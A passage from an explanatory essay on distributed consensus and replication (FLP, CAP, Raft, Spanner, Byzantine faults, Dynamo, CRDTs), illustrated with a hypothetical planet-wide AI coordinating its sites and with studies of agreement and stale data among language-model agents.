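If the step happens at Frankfurt, Frankfurt could stop responding just before it. The other sites must eventually decide without Frankfurt, since it may have crashed. If it was only slow, then when it resumes it can receive m immediately, which commits the system to north, or take the other step first and then receive m, which commits the system to south. The other sites have already decided by then, so one of these outcomes contradicts their decision.

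The network can therefore deliver each site's oldest waiting message in rotation, timing each delivery so that the outcome stays open. Every message arrives and every site keeps running, yet no site ever decides. As Gilbert and Lynch point out, no site crashes in this run. The sites fail to decide because one of them might crash, so they cannot wait to hear from everybody. If no site could crash, each could collect all the proposals and apply a fixed rule.

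The timing of a crash matters too. Fischer and colleagues gave a program that works without clocks if a majority of sites are working at the start and none crashes later. With five sites, each broadcasts its proposal and waits until it has received two others. Each then broadcasts a list of the sites whose messages it received, and waits until it has traced every site that could have influenced it, directly or through others. The sites can then all identify the same core group of at least three, and they decide by applying a fixed rule to that group's proposals. If a site crashes partway through, the others may wait forever for a message it never sent.

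The endless run in the FLP proof, in which the machines never reach a decision, requires messages to be delayed at the worst moment every time. *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility*, a post on the blog The Paper Trail, notes that engineers can make the chance of such a run as small as they like. An attacker who controlled the delays might be more of a problem than bad luck.

### Why CAP doesn't imply FLP, or the reverse

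CAP and FLP both show a conflict between guaranteeing that an answer is never wrong and guaranteeing that one eventually comes. CAP doesn't imply FLP, though, because its proof needs a network that loses messages, while in FLP every message arrives. An impossibility proof for the first kind of network doesn't cover the second.

FLP's impossibility result doesn't imply CAP's, because CAP concerns the easier task of sharing a value. Even on FLP's network, sites can share a value correctly by reading from and writing to majorities, as long as a majority of them stay alive. If partitions can last for ever, though, CAP does imply that consensus is impossible, because sites that could reach consensus could also maintain a shared value.

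### Ways round the theorem

Real networks deliver most messages promptly. In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer showed that this is enough to reach consensus, even if nobody can predict when delivery will be prompt. In one of their models, message delay has a limit, but the designer doesn't know it. In the other, the designer knows the limit, but it holds only after an unknown moment called the global stabilization time.

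The sites must never disagree, however badly the network behaves, but they have to reach a decision only if it eventually behaves well. Any program that solves consensus in the second model meets both requirements. If two sites ever disagreed, they would do so at some particular time, and the network could still become prompt afterward. The program would then have failed in a case it was supposed to handle.

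Dwork and colleagues also explain why a designer can't just choose a time limit and treat every site that misses it as faulty. If the limit is too short, every site soon counts as faulty, and the requirements of consensus don't cover what faulty sites decide.

Later work, which Gilbert and Lynch summarize, found that the prompt period needs to last only f + 2 rounds of messages, where f is the number of sites that may crash, and that no shorter period is enough. With five sites, two of which may crash, that is four rounds. Four rounds take 0.4 seconds over fibre between opposite points on the Earth, and about an hour and a half between Earth and Mars at their farthest. However long the prompt period lasts, consensus still requires that fewer than half of the sites crash.

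The FLP result assumes deterministic programs, so randomness offers another way around it. In 1983 Michael Ben-Or published a method in which sites that can't settle on a value toss coins and try again. A run could still go on forever, but only if the coins kept falling badly, which has probability zero. The sites never disagree, but nobody can say in advance how many rounds they will need.

A designer could also require less agreement. In k-set agreement, the sites may output up to k different values instead of one. On a network without clocks, this is possible if and only if at most k − 1 sites can crash. A singleton could use it for storm forecasts if two rival forecasts were acceptable, but not for the ports, which need a single answer.

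### Five sites split three and two

Most working systems use majorities and a leader. The best-known protocols are Paxos, which Leslie Lamport devised, and Raft, which Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout later designed to be easier to understand. Both rely on quorums, which are groups of sites large enough that any two groups share a member. A quorum is usually a majority of the sites.

Suppose São Paulo and Sydney join the three sites. Raft divides time into numbered terms, and each site may vote for one leader per term. Singapore leads in term 7, the shared list has 100 entries, and 90 units of the drug remain. Then a failure cuts Singapore and Sydney off from Virginia, Frankfurt and São Paulo.

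1. Somebody asks Singapore for 50 units. It writes the request in its own list as entry 101 and sends it to the others. Only Sydney acknowledges it. Two sites out of five are not a majority, so Singapore can't confirm the entry and must not release the drug.
2. The other three stop receiving the leader's regular signals. Each waits for a randomly chosen time, so that they don't all act at once. Virginia's time runs out first. It starts term 8, votes for itself and asks for votes, and Frankfurt and São Paulo give theirs.
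3. Somebody asks Virginia for 60 units. It writes *this* as entry 101. Frankfurt and São Paulo acknowledge it, so three sites hold the entry, Virginia confirms it and the handout goes ahead.
4. Engineers repair the link. Singapore receives a message marked term 8, which is higher than its own, and stops leading. It deletes its unconfirmed entry and copies Virginia's. The request for 50 units has to start again, and now it fails.

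No later leader can undo Virginia's entry. To win an election, a site needs three votes, and any three of the five sites include at least one that holds the entry. In Raft, a site does not vote for a candidate whose list is less up to date than its own. In Paxos, a site can become leader without the latest entries, but it has to ask a majority what they have already accepted and continue from there.

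Singapore and Sydney can't safely decide as a pair, because they can't tell whether the other three sites have crashed or a cable has been cut and Virginia's group is still working normally. Deciding would be harmless if the other three had crashed. But if the cable had been cut, a rule that let any two sites decide would lead both groups to hand out drugs, and the AI would again promise 110 units out of 90. So the minority must stop deciding until the partition ends.

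If the five sites split into groups of two, two and one, no group has a majority, and the list stays frozen until two of the groups reconnect. FLP also applies here, because three candidates could split the votes in term after term and nobody would ever win. The random waiting times make a long run of split votes very unlikely.

When all links are working, a leader in Virginia needs only two acknowledgements. The one from Frankfurt takes at least 65 milliseconds over fibre and the one from São Paulo about 77, so the AI can settle an entry in about 77 milliseconds without waiting for Asia. In *Spanner*, Corbett, Dean and colleagues (2012) describe a Google database that runs Paxos across data centres. They expected most applications to shorten the wait further by keeping their three to five copies within one region, accepting a greater risk from a regional disaster.

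### Leases, and waiting out the clock

After step 2, Singapore may not have received the news that Virginia has replaced it. If somebody asks Singapore how much of the drug is left, it could give the outdated answer of 90. To prevent this, the leader can check with a majority of sites before every answer, which is slow. It can also hold a lease, which is a promise by a majority of sites not to accept a different leader for a fixed time.

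Spanner's leases last ten seconds by default, and the leader renews them as it works. While its lease holds, the leader can answer reads from its own copy, because no other leader can exist. When the lease runs out, the leader has to stop. If a leader fails, the others must wait for its lease to expire before one of them can take over. Corbett and colleagues tested this with five groups of servers, all the leaders in one group, and clients sending 50,000 reads a second. When they shut down the leaders' group without warning, the rate of completed reads fell almost to zero and took about ten seconds to recover. When they gave the leaders time to hand over, the rate dipped by only 3–4%. Shutting down a group with no leaders had no effect on reads. A leader on Earth that depended on voters on Mars would need leases longer than the 45-minute round trip, so its failure could stop decisions for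 most of an hour.

Leases depend on clocks. A site whose clock runs slow may go on leading after its lease has expired by the other sites' clocks. To handle this, Spanner gives a server that requests the time an earliest and a latest possible value, with the true time between them. The uncertainty, half the width of that range, averages about 4 milliseconds. It rises from about 1 to 7 milliseconds as a server's clock drifts, then falls back when the clock is corrected every 30 seconds. The time comes from GPS receivers and atomic clocks, which Google combined because they fail in different ways. A radio jammer, for example, can disable GPS but doesn't affect an atomic clock.

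Spanner also uses this range to timestamp writes in their true order. Suppose Virginia is recording a handout, and its clock gives a time between 12:00:00.000 and 12:00:00.008. Virginia stamps the handout with the later time, then keeps it hidden until the earliest time in its clock's range has passed 12:00:00.008. This delay, called commit wait, ensures that the stamp is in the past by the time anyone can see the handout. Any write that begins afterwards gets a stamp no earlier than the latest possible current time, so its stamp must be higher. The stamps therefore match the real order of events, even if the two writes happen on opposite sides of the planet.

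The expected commit wait is at least twice the average uncertainty, or about 8 milliseconds. In a test with one copy, commit wait added about 5 milliseconds to a write that otherwise took 9, probably because the wait overlaps with other work. On a planetary scale, the wait is short compared with the 77 milliseconds it takes to collect the votes.

Timestamps also help a site that is cut off. Each copy records the time up to which its data is complete, and can correctly answer any question about an earlier moment. Singapore could report exactly how much of the drug remained at noon, though not how much remains now. It would need its own time source, as Google's data centres have. A server cut off from every reference clock must assume that its clock drifts by 200 microseconds a second, which adds up to 17 seconds of uncertainty in a day.

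CAP still applies to Spanner, which stops accepting changes to a group of copies when a partition leaves the group without a majority. Google's figures from 2017 suggest this rarely mattered. The version Google used internally was available more than 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Network trouble caused 7.6% of its incidents, while mistakes by the database's users, such as overloading it, caused 52.5%. Individual data centres and regions did lose contact with the rest, but large groups of data centres were never cut off from each other.

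Google owns the network that carries this traffic, and each data centre typically has at least three independent fibres. An AI that owned a planet's cables could do the same. However, these are Google's figures about its own product, and they come from a period when nobody was physically attacking its data centres to bring the database down.

### Forty-three seconds at GitHub

GitHub, whose file servers had shut each other down in 2012, had a worse partition six years later. According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), engineers replacing faulty optical equipment cut off its main data centre on the US East Coast for 43 seconds. The service took 24 hours and 11 minutes to recover.

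GitHub ran a program called Orchestrator that used Raft to choose which database servers accepted changes. When the eastern data centre dropped out, the copies of Orchestrator on the West Coast and in an eastern public cloud formed a majority. They chose new main servers in the west, as Raft allows a majority to do.

But the databases themselves weren't using Raft. Servers in the east had accepted a few seconds of changes that hadn't yet reached the west. Once the link came back, applications began writing to the new western servers, so each coast had changes that the other lacked. Returning control to the east would have discarded the changes accepted in the west, which soon came to nearly 40 minutes of work. Staying in the west made the site unusable for many people, because applications on the East Coast couldn't cope with a cross-country round trip for most of their database calls.

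GitHub decided to protect the data and accept a longer outage. Engineers restored databases from backups, let them catch up with the west, and then moved control back. One of the busiest groups of databases had 954 stranded changes in the east. Staff had to work out which of these kinds of changes software could merge and which required asking users. Some users had already repeated the action themselves.

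The sites' agreement on a leader did not protect changes that the old leader had accepted before a majority held them. Under Raft, those 954 changes would have remained unconfirmed, and GitHub would not have reported them as successful. A planetary AI that voted on its leaders but let each leader act on its own authority would have the same weakness, and it couldn't take back doses already given to patients.

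### Why corrupted sites are harder to outvote

Everything so far assumes that a faulty site goes silent. A site under an attacker's control, or with a serious software fault, can do anything, including sending different messages to different sites. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault.

Suppose Frankfurt, Virginia and Singapore make decisions by a vote of two out of three, and Frankfurt is corrupted. Frankfurt tells Virginia that it votes to shut the northern port and tells Singapore that it votes to shut the southern one. If the link between Virginia and Singapore is slow, each counts its own vote and Frankfurt's as a majority before hearing from the other. Both ports then close, because the only site in both majorities is the corrupted one.

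A fourth site fixes this. If Sydney is added and a decision needs three votes, any two deciding groups share at least two sites. At most one of those is corrupted, and the other votes only once. In general, if f of n sites may be corrupted, those f may also refuse to answer, so the other n − f must be able to decide without them. Two groups of n − f sites share at least n − 2f sites. To guarantee that one of these is honest, n − 2f must be greater than f, so n must be greater than 3f.

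Dwork and colleagues proved that digital signatures don't reduce this number on a network where messages only sometimes arrive promptly. Frankfurt's two signed votes would prove that it had cheated, but only after Virginia and Singapore had compared them, and by then both ports would be shut. If the network always delivered messages within a known time, signatures would let the sites tolerate any number of corrupted members.

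| Sites | Crashed sites tolerated | Votes needed | Corrupted sites tolerated | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | – |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 7 |

Guarding against corrupted sites requires a higher voting threshold, which makes partitions more damaging. Seven sites that guard only against crashes can keep working after losing contact with three. If they guard against two corrupted sites, they need five votes, and a split of four against three stops both sides. A singleton therefore has to weigh the risk of corrupted sites against the risk of partitions.

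### Do identical copies fail independently?

The formula holds whatever causes the faults, but the choice of f usually assumes that several sites rarely fail together. Suppose each of seven sites has a 1% chance of being corrupted on a given day. If those chances are independent, three or more sites are corrupted together on about one day in 29,000. If all seven also share a flaw that some event triggers on one day in 1,000, the AI loses its protection about thirty times as often, and adding more copies with the same flaw doesn't help.

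Some faults, such as fires, worn-out processors and break-ins, strike sites separately. But sites that run the same trained network would probably misread a misleading input in the same way. The two biggest Spanner outages in Google's 2017 figures both came from software bugs that hit every copy of a database at once, even though the copies were far apart.

Consensus does not protect against a shared mistake. If all seven sites wrongly conclude that a dam is about to fail, they will agree quickly and validly to open the floodgates. The obvious remedy is to make the sites different, as Google did with its clocks. In an AI, however, sites with differently trained networks may have slightly different goals.

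### Can language models agree by talking?

If the sites of an AI were language models, they might try to reach decisions by discussion. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. In groups of 4, 8 or 16, each agent started with its own random number between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent proposed a number with a short justification, saw the others' proposals and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if the agents stopped within 50 rounds and all held the same number, which had to be one of the starting numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer one number to another.

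In 600 runs with no hostile agents, the groups succeeded 41.6% of the time. The success rate was 67.4% with the larger model and 15.8% with the smaller one. The rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Mentioning in the instructions that hostile agents might exist lowered the larger model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

The researchers then added between one and four hostile agents to eight honest copies of the larger model. Even one made agreement collapse. The groups usually ran out of time and seldom settled on a bad number. The hostile agents had less freedom than true Byzantine faults because they had to send everyone the same message.

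FLP doesn't explain these failures, because every message arrived on time and no agent crashed. Without hostile agents, a few lines of ordinary code would solve the problem in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number proposed. So the experiment is evidence about unaided conversation between small models, and we can infer little from it about what a better-designed system could do. Berdoz and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one hostile strategy and two sizes from one model family. The gap between the two sizes suggests that stronger models would do better. Still, the experiment shows that copies of one network can fail to agree on a number even when they have no stake in which number is chosen.

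*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a different difficulty, which is that language models change their answers when they read each other's reasoning. In the paper's example, three agents answer a sum with 17, 17 and 13. After they share their working, one agent corrects its answer from 17 to 13, so the majority is now 13. A system that stopped at the first majority would have output 17, which is wrong.

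The Aegean protocol elects a leader much as Raft does. In each round the leader sends every agent a set of the group's latest solutions, then collects revised ones until a majority of agents have replied. It accepts an answer only when enough agents have given it for enough rounds in a row, by default two agents out of three for two rounds. On a set of school mathematics problems, accepting after one round gave 85% accuracy, and waiting for two gave about 98%. Because Aegean doesn't wait for the slowest agent, it was 1.2 to 20 times faster than a system that did, and its accuracy stayed within 2.5 percentage points of that system's. Those tests used a mix of models.

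Aegean's guarantees cover agents that crash but not hostile ones, and they assume that an agent shown several solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. Ruan and colleagues say their tests support this assumption. But on one set of competition problems, a weak model improved from 3% to 54.4% after seeing the work of a stronger model that had scored 70% on its own. If the assumption held strictly, the weak model would have reached 70% too. Aegean may also output several answers in succession, provided that they don't get worse. This is acceptable for a mathematics problem, but not for an order to dose a city's water.

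They also ran Aegean on three to seven identical copies of Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on the school problems rose only from 88.3% to 90%. That is roughly what one would expect if the copies tend to make the same mistakes, though the test wasn't designed to measure that.

A planetary AI could separate reasoning from voting. Each site could discuss the ports and change its mind for as long as time allowed. Ordinary software would then record one vote per site in each term, and the site couldn't change that vote even if it later reached a better conclusion.

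## Acting while cut off and merging afterwards

A majority vote stops the sites from contradicting each other, but the smaller side of a partition can't decide anything until the link returns. For many jobs, that delay would do more harm than an occasional mistake. To keep every site working, designers let each one accept changes on its own, and the sites merge their changes once they can communicate again.

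### A shopping cart that accepts every change

Amazon built its Dynamo database on this principle. *Amazon's Dynamo* (All Things Distributed, 2007), which contains the engineers' full conference paper, explains that customers had to be able to change their shopping carts even while tornados were destroying data centres. Dynamo therefore accepts the change and leaves any contradiction to be resolved when the cart is next read.

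Each Dynamo database has three settings. N is the number of copies of each item, R is the number of copies that must reply before a read finishes, and W is the number that must confirm a write. If R + W is greater than N, any R copies include at least one of the W that confirmed the latest write. Amazon commonly used N = 3, R = 2 and W = 2.

Dynamo relaxes this ordinary quorum rule. If one of an item's usual servers is out of reach, the next healthy server on a list stands in for it and hands the data over later, an arrangement the engineers call a sloppy quorum. When Singapore and Sydney lost contact with the other three sites, Raft stopped Singapore from confirming anything. Under Dynamo's rule, Singapore and Sydney could confirm one write while Virginia and Frankfurt confirmed a different one, and no read on either side would reach both.

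To sort this out afterwards, Dynamo labels every version of an item with a version vector (the engineers say "vector clock"). The label lists the servers that have written to the item and how many times each has done so. This table adapts the engineers' example to a cart and three sites:

| Version | Change | Label | Cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Virginia creates the cart | Virginia 1 | tea |
| D2 | Virginia adds a cup | Virginia 2 | tea, cup |
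| D3 | Frankfurt starts from D2 and deletes the cup | Virginia 2, Frankfurt 1 | tea |
| D4 | Singapore starts from D2 and adds a kettle | Virginia 2, Singapore 1 | tea, cup, kettle |
| D5 | Virginia merges D3 and D4 | Virginia 3, Frankfurt 1, Singapore 1 | tea, cup, kettle |

If no count in one version's label is higher than the matching count in another's, the first version is an ancestor of the second and Dynamo can discard it. D2 is an ancestor of D3. Neither D3 nor D4 is an ancestor of the other, because D3 has the higher count for Frankfurt and D4 has the higher count for Singapore, so Dynamo keeps both and gives both to the next reader. The cart software then keeps every item in either version, and the cup that the customer deleted comes back.

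Amazon accepted that deleted items could reappear because losing an addition would be worse, and a customer can always delete an item again. Which error is worse depends on the data, though. If the list held the names of people allowed into a vault, restoring a deleted name would be worse than losing an added one.

Over 24 hours, the engineers found that the cart service received exactly one version in 99.94% of requests, two in 0.00057%, three in 0.00047% and four in 0.00009%. About 0.06% of requests are missing from these figures, so the share that received more than one version could be anywhere from 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 1,700. According to All Things Distributed, increases in the number of versions came from several programs, usually automated, writing to the same item at once, and not from failures. So we can learn little from these figures about a long partition, in which every item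 that both sides change ends up with rival versions.

### How often a read is stale

Some operators of databases like Dynamo set R and W to 1, so that a read or write finishes as soon as one copy replies. Bailis, Venkataraman and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilistically Bounded Staleness for Practical Partial Quorums*, worked out how often such a read is stale. Suppose a write reaches W of the N copies, picked at random, and spreads no further. A read then picks R copies at random. It is stale if all R of them come from the N − W copies that missed the write, and the chance of that is

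p = C(N − W, R) / C(N, R)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. With three copies, one read and one write, p = C(2, 1) / C(3, 1) = 2/3. Two reads in three return old data. If each write has to reach two copies, p falls to 1/3.

If a read misses the latest write with probability p, it misses all of the last k writes with probability p^k. For k = 10 this is 1.7% even when each read and write uses only one replica, so more than 98% of reads return one of the ten latest versions. That is good enough for the height of a river, where the tenth-latest reading may be only minutes old, but much less adequate for a plan, because even the previous version may shut the wrong port.

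In practice a write keeps spreading to other copies after it has finished, so a two-thirds chance of a stale read is the worst case. Bailis and colleagues simulated three data centres on different continents, with 75 milliseconds for each message between them. A read made immediately after a write finished had a 33% chance of being fresh, which matches the formula. After 113 milliseconds the chance was 99.9%. In return, 99.9% of reads with R = 1 finished within 3.4 milliseconds, compared with 151 milliseconds if each read had to wait for two copies.

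A few very slow writes can worsen these figures more than a generally slow network. In a simulation fitted to data from the company Yammer, 89.3% of reads were fresh immediately after a write, but reaching 99.9% took 1.4 seconds.

All of this assumes normal operation. During a partition, Singapore reads its own copy rather than one picked at random, so it misses every change made in Virginia until the link returns. An average over all sites would hide this.

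A connected site can act on the first reply and compare it with the other copies' replies as they arrive, so it can at least find out if it was wrong. This suits actions that the site can reverse half a second later.

### The most that an always-available system can promise

Eventual consistency requires only that replicas end up equal if updates stop and messages get through. Until then, it puts almost no limit on what each replica may show. Suppose Virginia records that the northern port is shut, and Frankfurt reads this and orders ships to the southern port. If Frankfurt's order reaches Singapore before Virginia's record does, Singapore sees the ships change course but not the closure that explains it.

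Causal consistency rules this out. If one update could have influenced another, no site shows the second without the first. Updates that couldn't have influenced each other may appear in different orders at different sites. *Consistency, Availability, and Convergence* (Mahajan, Alvisi and Dahlin, 2011) defines causal consistency using a graph of reads and writes. It must be possible to arrange all of them in a graph without loops that keeps each site's own operations in order. Each read returns the latest writes to that item that come before it in the graph. If two of these writes have no order between them, the read returns both.

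They also defined a slightly stronger version, real-time causal consistency, which adds that if one operation finishes before another begins, the later one can't be ordered first. They proved that no stronger guarantee is possible for a system that always answers and converges. Their version of convergence requires that any two sites can reach the same state after one sends messages to the other and the other then sends messages back.

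The convergence requirement is meant to exclude useless systems. If sites never exchanged messages and each returned only its own latest write, the system would always answer, and by the formal definition it would be more consistent than a causally consistent one.

For the proof, suppose some system always answers, converges and forbids a sequence of events that real-time causal consistency allows. An adversary who controls the network makes the same requests in the same order. It delivers to each site only the messages carrying the writes that came before in the forbidden sequence, and holds back the rest. The sites have to answer because the system is always available, and the messages they receive have to be enough to bring them up to date because it converges. Every read therefore returns what it returned in the forbidden sequence, so the system has produced the sequence it was supposed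 to forbid.

The same researchers described a system that reaches this limit. Each site stores its updates in a log with version vectors, answers every read from its own copy, and periodically sends its log to all the other sites. Dynamo does much of this too, but with less strict ordering of updates.

Attiya, Ellen and Morrison (2015), in *Limitations of highly-available eventually-consistent data stores*, used a different model to find a similar limit for registers that keep every conflicting value, like the cart with two versions. Under certain assumptions, no eventually consistent store of such registers can satisfy a model strictly stronger than observable causal consistency, which is itself somewhat stronger than causal consistency and covers cases in which readers can work out that two writes happened independently. They also showed that a causally consistent store of this kind must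 sometimes send messages longer than any fixed limit. Dynamo, by contrast, drops the oldest entry from a version vector that reaches a set length, such as ten, so it can fail to recognize that one version is an ancestor of another. Its engineers had not seen this cause trouble in production, but a partition that forced many servers to write to the same item would make such trouble more likely.

*Arbitration-Free Consistency is Available (and Vice Versa)* (Attiya, Enea and Román-Calvo, 2025) proves more generally that every copy can answer immediately if and only if the system never needs a single order of all operations to decide what a read returns. Messages can establish which of two events came first only if they connect the two.

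Sites that keep acting while cut off cannot guarantee that none of them is ever more than a few updates behind, though managers of a planetary AI would certainly want that guarantee. Suppose a read may miss at most the two latest changes to a record, and all operations must fit a single order that keeps each site's own sequence. Virginia changes the northern port's record three times and then reads the southern port's. Singapore changes the southern port's record three times and then reads the northern port's. If no messages pass between them, each site sees none of the other's changes. But in any such order, one of the two reads comes last, after all three of the other site's changes, so it should have seen at least the first of them.

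Causal consistency also restricts how machinery can switch between sites. According to Jepsen, which tests databases for consistency errors, a system in which *any* server must be able to answer has to give up causal consistency. Suppose a pump in Malaysia has been following Singapore and then switches to Frankfurt. Frankfurt may lack updates that the pump has already acted on, so the pump would see an older state than it saw before. To prevent this, Frankfurt can refuse to serve the pump until the missing updates arrive, or the pump can stay with Singapore.

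Corrupted sites are less of a problem here than in voting. A corrupted site in Frankfurt can send conflicting messages to Virginia and Singapore. Mahajan and colleagues noted that in several earlier designs this could permanently separate honest sites from each other. Their remedy treats the conflicting messages as if they came from several sites, and accepts only a limited number of such splits from any one source. It works with any number of corrupted sites because it doesn't need a majority, but a corrupted site's reports can still be false.

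### Catching up after the repair

A cut-off site can't guarantee that its data is only slightly out of date, but it can guarantee that it will catch up once the network has gone for longer than a fixed time t without losing a message. Gilbert and Lynch call this Delayed-t consistency. The distance between the sites sets a minimum for t.

A site that writes a value waits a fixed time for the central site to reply. If no reply comes, it reports success to the user anyway and keeps resending the value. The interval t has to be longer than four of these waits for the resending to fit. Four waits take about 0.6 seconds between Virginia and Singapore, and about three hours between Earth and Mars at their farthest.

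The guarantee has two weaknesses for a planet. A single lost message restarts the interval, and the guarantee limits how long old data can survive but not which version is kept. Suppose Singapore changes the plan on the first day of an 88-day partition and Virginia, the central site, changes it on day 30. Virginia numbers values as they arrive, so Singapore's version gets the higher number on day 88, and all the sites agree on a plan that is nearly three months old instead of the newer one. The definition allows this because there was no interval without lost messages between the two changes.

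### Data that merges in any order

Dynamo left merging to each application's programmers. Conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs) have been available since 2011, when Marc Shapiro and three colleagues named them. They merge by a fixed rule, so no program or person has to settle a conflict later.

The *WP2 report* from SyncFree, a European research project, distinguishes two kinds of CRDT. In a state-based CRDT, sites exchange whole copies of the data and merge them into one that reflects every update made to either. In an operation-based CRDT, sites send only the updates, which takes much less bandwidth, but the network must deliver them reliably and in causal order.

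For the state-based kind, merging has to satisfy three laws. Write a ⊔ b for the result of merging copies a and b.

- It is commutative: a ⊔ b = b ⊔ a. Frankfurt may hear from Virginia before Singapore or after.
- It is associative: (a ⊔ b) ⊔ c = a ⊔ (b ⊔ c). Two sites may merge with each other before they reach the third.
- It is idempotent: a ⊔ a = a. The network may deliver the same copy twice, for example if the sender never received a confirmation.

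A site's own changes must also only add to its copy, so that merging the old copy with the new one gives the new one.

The union of sets satisfies all three laws, but addition fails the third. If Virginia has treated 3 patients and Singapore 5, and they merge by adding, the total is 8, but if Singapore's figure arrives twice, the total becomes 13. The usual solution is to keep a separate count for each site and take the larger figure for each when merging. The merged record is "Virginia 3, Singapore 5" however often the messages arrive, and any site can add the two to get 8.

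The shopping cart failed because deleting the cup made the set smaller. The union of {tea, cup} and {tea} is {tea, cup}, so any old copy can bring the cup back. To prevent this, the system can keep one set of added items, each with its own tag, and a second set of the tags of deleted items. Both sets only grow, and the cart contains the items in the first set whose tags are not in the second. When D3 and D4 merge, the cup's tag is in the second set, so the cup stays out. If Singapore had added another cup in the meantime, that cup would have a new tag and would remain. Sites have to store each deletion at least until they have confirmation that every other site has received it, so a site that is cut off for 88 days prevents every site from discarding new deletions until it reconnects.

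The three laws guarantee that all sites agree, but not that the result is sensible. Keeping the version with the latest timestamp, with a fixed rule for ties, satisfies them but silently discards one of the two changes. The laws also don't cover relations between items. *Don't Get Stuck in the CON Game (V3)*, by the database architect Pat Helland, describes convergence as a property of individual objects and their merge functions. If Virginia shuts the northern port and Singapore the southern, each port's record merges correctly and all sites agree that both ports are shut, even if one needed to stay open.

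### Merging what the sites have observed

A log of observations is the best case for this kind of merging, because entries don't conflict and none need to be deleted. If a sensor turns out to be faulty, a site can add an entry withdrawing that sensor's readings. Bailis and colleagues list logs among the structures that tolerate weak consistency well.

Suppose the sites want to know whether someone has poisoned a reservoir. Before any readings, the odds are 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. Each reading multiplies the odds by its probability if there is poison divided by its probability if there isn't. This factor is 4 for reading A, 5 for reading B and ½ for reading C, which is evidence against poison. Assume the readings are independent, given whether the reservoir is poisoned.

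A partition leaves Virginia with evidence A and B, and Singapore with evidence B and C. Virginia's odds are 1/10 × 4 × 5 = 2, a probability of 67%. Singapore's are 1/10 × 5 × ½ = ¼, or 20%. The sites disagree because they have different evidence, and neither has made a mistake or become disloyal.

When the link returns, each site takes the union of the two logs, which is {A, B, C}, and recalculates from the start. The odds are 1/10 × 4 × 5 × ½ = 1, so both now believe there is a 50% chance of poison. The order of the readings doesn't matter, and neither does how many times a message arrives, because the union contains each reading only once.

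This works only if the entries have labels. Without them, Virginia might hold two readings that each have a factor of 5 and be unable to tell whether they came from two sensors or one. The same problem arises if the sites exchange conclusions instead of readings. Virginia's evidence has multiplied the odds by 20 and Singapore's by 2.5. Applying both factors gives odds of 5, a probability of 83%, but this counts B twice.

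The error grows if conclusions keep circulating. Suppose reading B is the only evidence, and each site gets it back as another site's conclusion. The probability rises from 33% when B is counted once to 71%, 93% and 98% when it is counted two, three and four times. An AI that mistook its own returning conclusions for new evidence could dose a city's water based on one sensor reading.

Labels can be short. If each site numbers its own readings, Virginia can record that it has included Singapore's readings up to number 812 and ignore any numbered 812 or lower that arrive later. This is a version vector again, and it works as long as each site's readings arrive without gaps.

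But a label has to identify the source of the evidence. If Virginia and Singapore both analyse the same satellite image and log their findings separately, the union contains two entries that aren't independent, and the calculation overstates the evidence. Recognising shared sources is harder than merging the sets, and I doubt any fixed rule would catch every case.

The volume of data is manageable. If Singapore logged one 100-byte observation per millisecond for 88 days, sending the resulting 760 gigabytes would take about ten minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. Recalculating beliefs from billions of entries might take longer, but a superintelligence would probably have enough computing power to do it.

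Sites with the same log will reach the same beliefs only if they also start with the same odds and calculate in the same way. A language model that reads the log as text may reach different conclusions if the entries are in a different order, and one that picks its words partly at random may do so even when the input is identical. The sites would be safer sorting the log by a fixed rule and calculating the important probabilities with ordinary software. Goals may be harder to merge than logs, because two amended goal texts may contradict each other.

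### Partitions that never end

Kleppmann pointed out that even eventual consistency is impossible if no message ever gets through. On a planet, somebody can nearly always lay another cable or launch another satellite, so a partition would be permanent only if one side were destroyed or nobody repaired anything.

An AI that had spread between distant galaxies would have no such remedy. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, a signal sent today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than about 16 billion light-years away. Closer galaxies will also cross that limit, unless gravity binds them to ours. Relays don't help, because a relayed signal travels no faster than a direct one. Gravity holds the Milky Way together, so an AI within it won't face this problem.

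Two sites that had passed beyond each other's horizon would share only the log entries they had exchanged in time. Each would keep adding entries that the other could never receive, and their beliefs could diverge without limit. CRDTs would still be safe to use, in that nothing would go wrong if a message did arrive, but their guarantee that copies become equal would never take effect. But sites that can't signal each other also can't close each other's ports or spend each other's supplies, so most of the conflicts that merging is meant to resolve would not arise.

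### Language-model agents that act on old data

A site can act on old data even when its network connection works. A language model takes in nothing new while it composes an answer, which can take seconds or minutes. During that time it is much like a cut-off site.

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems*, studied what happens when several language model agents share a memory. In his constructed example, a flight-booking agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and begins drafting the booking. Meanwhile the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books a flight for 14 June, although no component has failed.

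Khan calls this stale generation and describes four other anomalies. An agent may choose a tool that is no longer available by the time it acts (a phantom tool). It may build on another agent's work that is later withdrawn (a causal cascade). Actions in the outside world may happen in a different order from the one the system recorded. Agents may also read copies of the memory that disagree (a split view). The split view is the closest to a planetary AI's problem, but Khan's main model has a single shared memory, so he treats it separately and only in a formal proof.

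Khan ran a detector for these anomalies on 700 artificial records and 300 GPT-4o sessions. Stale generation occurred in 1% of the sessions where agents planned and then carried out a task, 35% of those where they sorted incoming cases, and 100% of those where they edited and reviewed a document. To check the detector, he designed the first and last kinds of task to produce those results, so the figures don't show how common the problem is in ordinary use.

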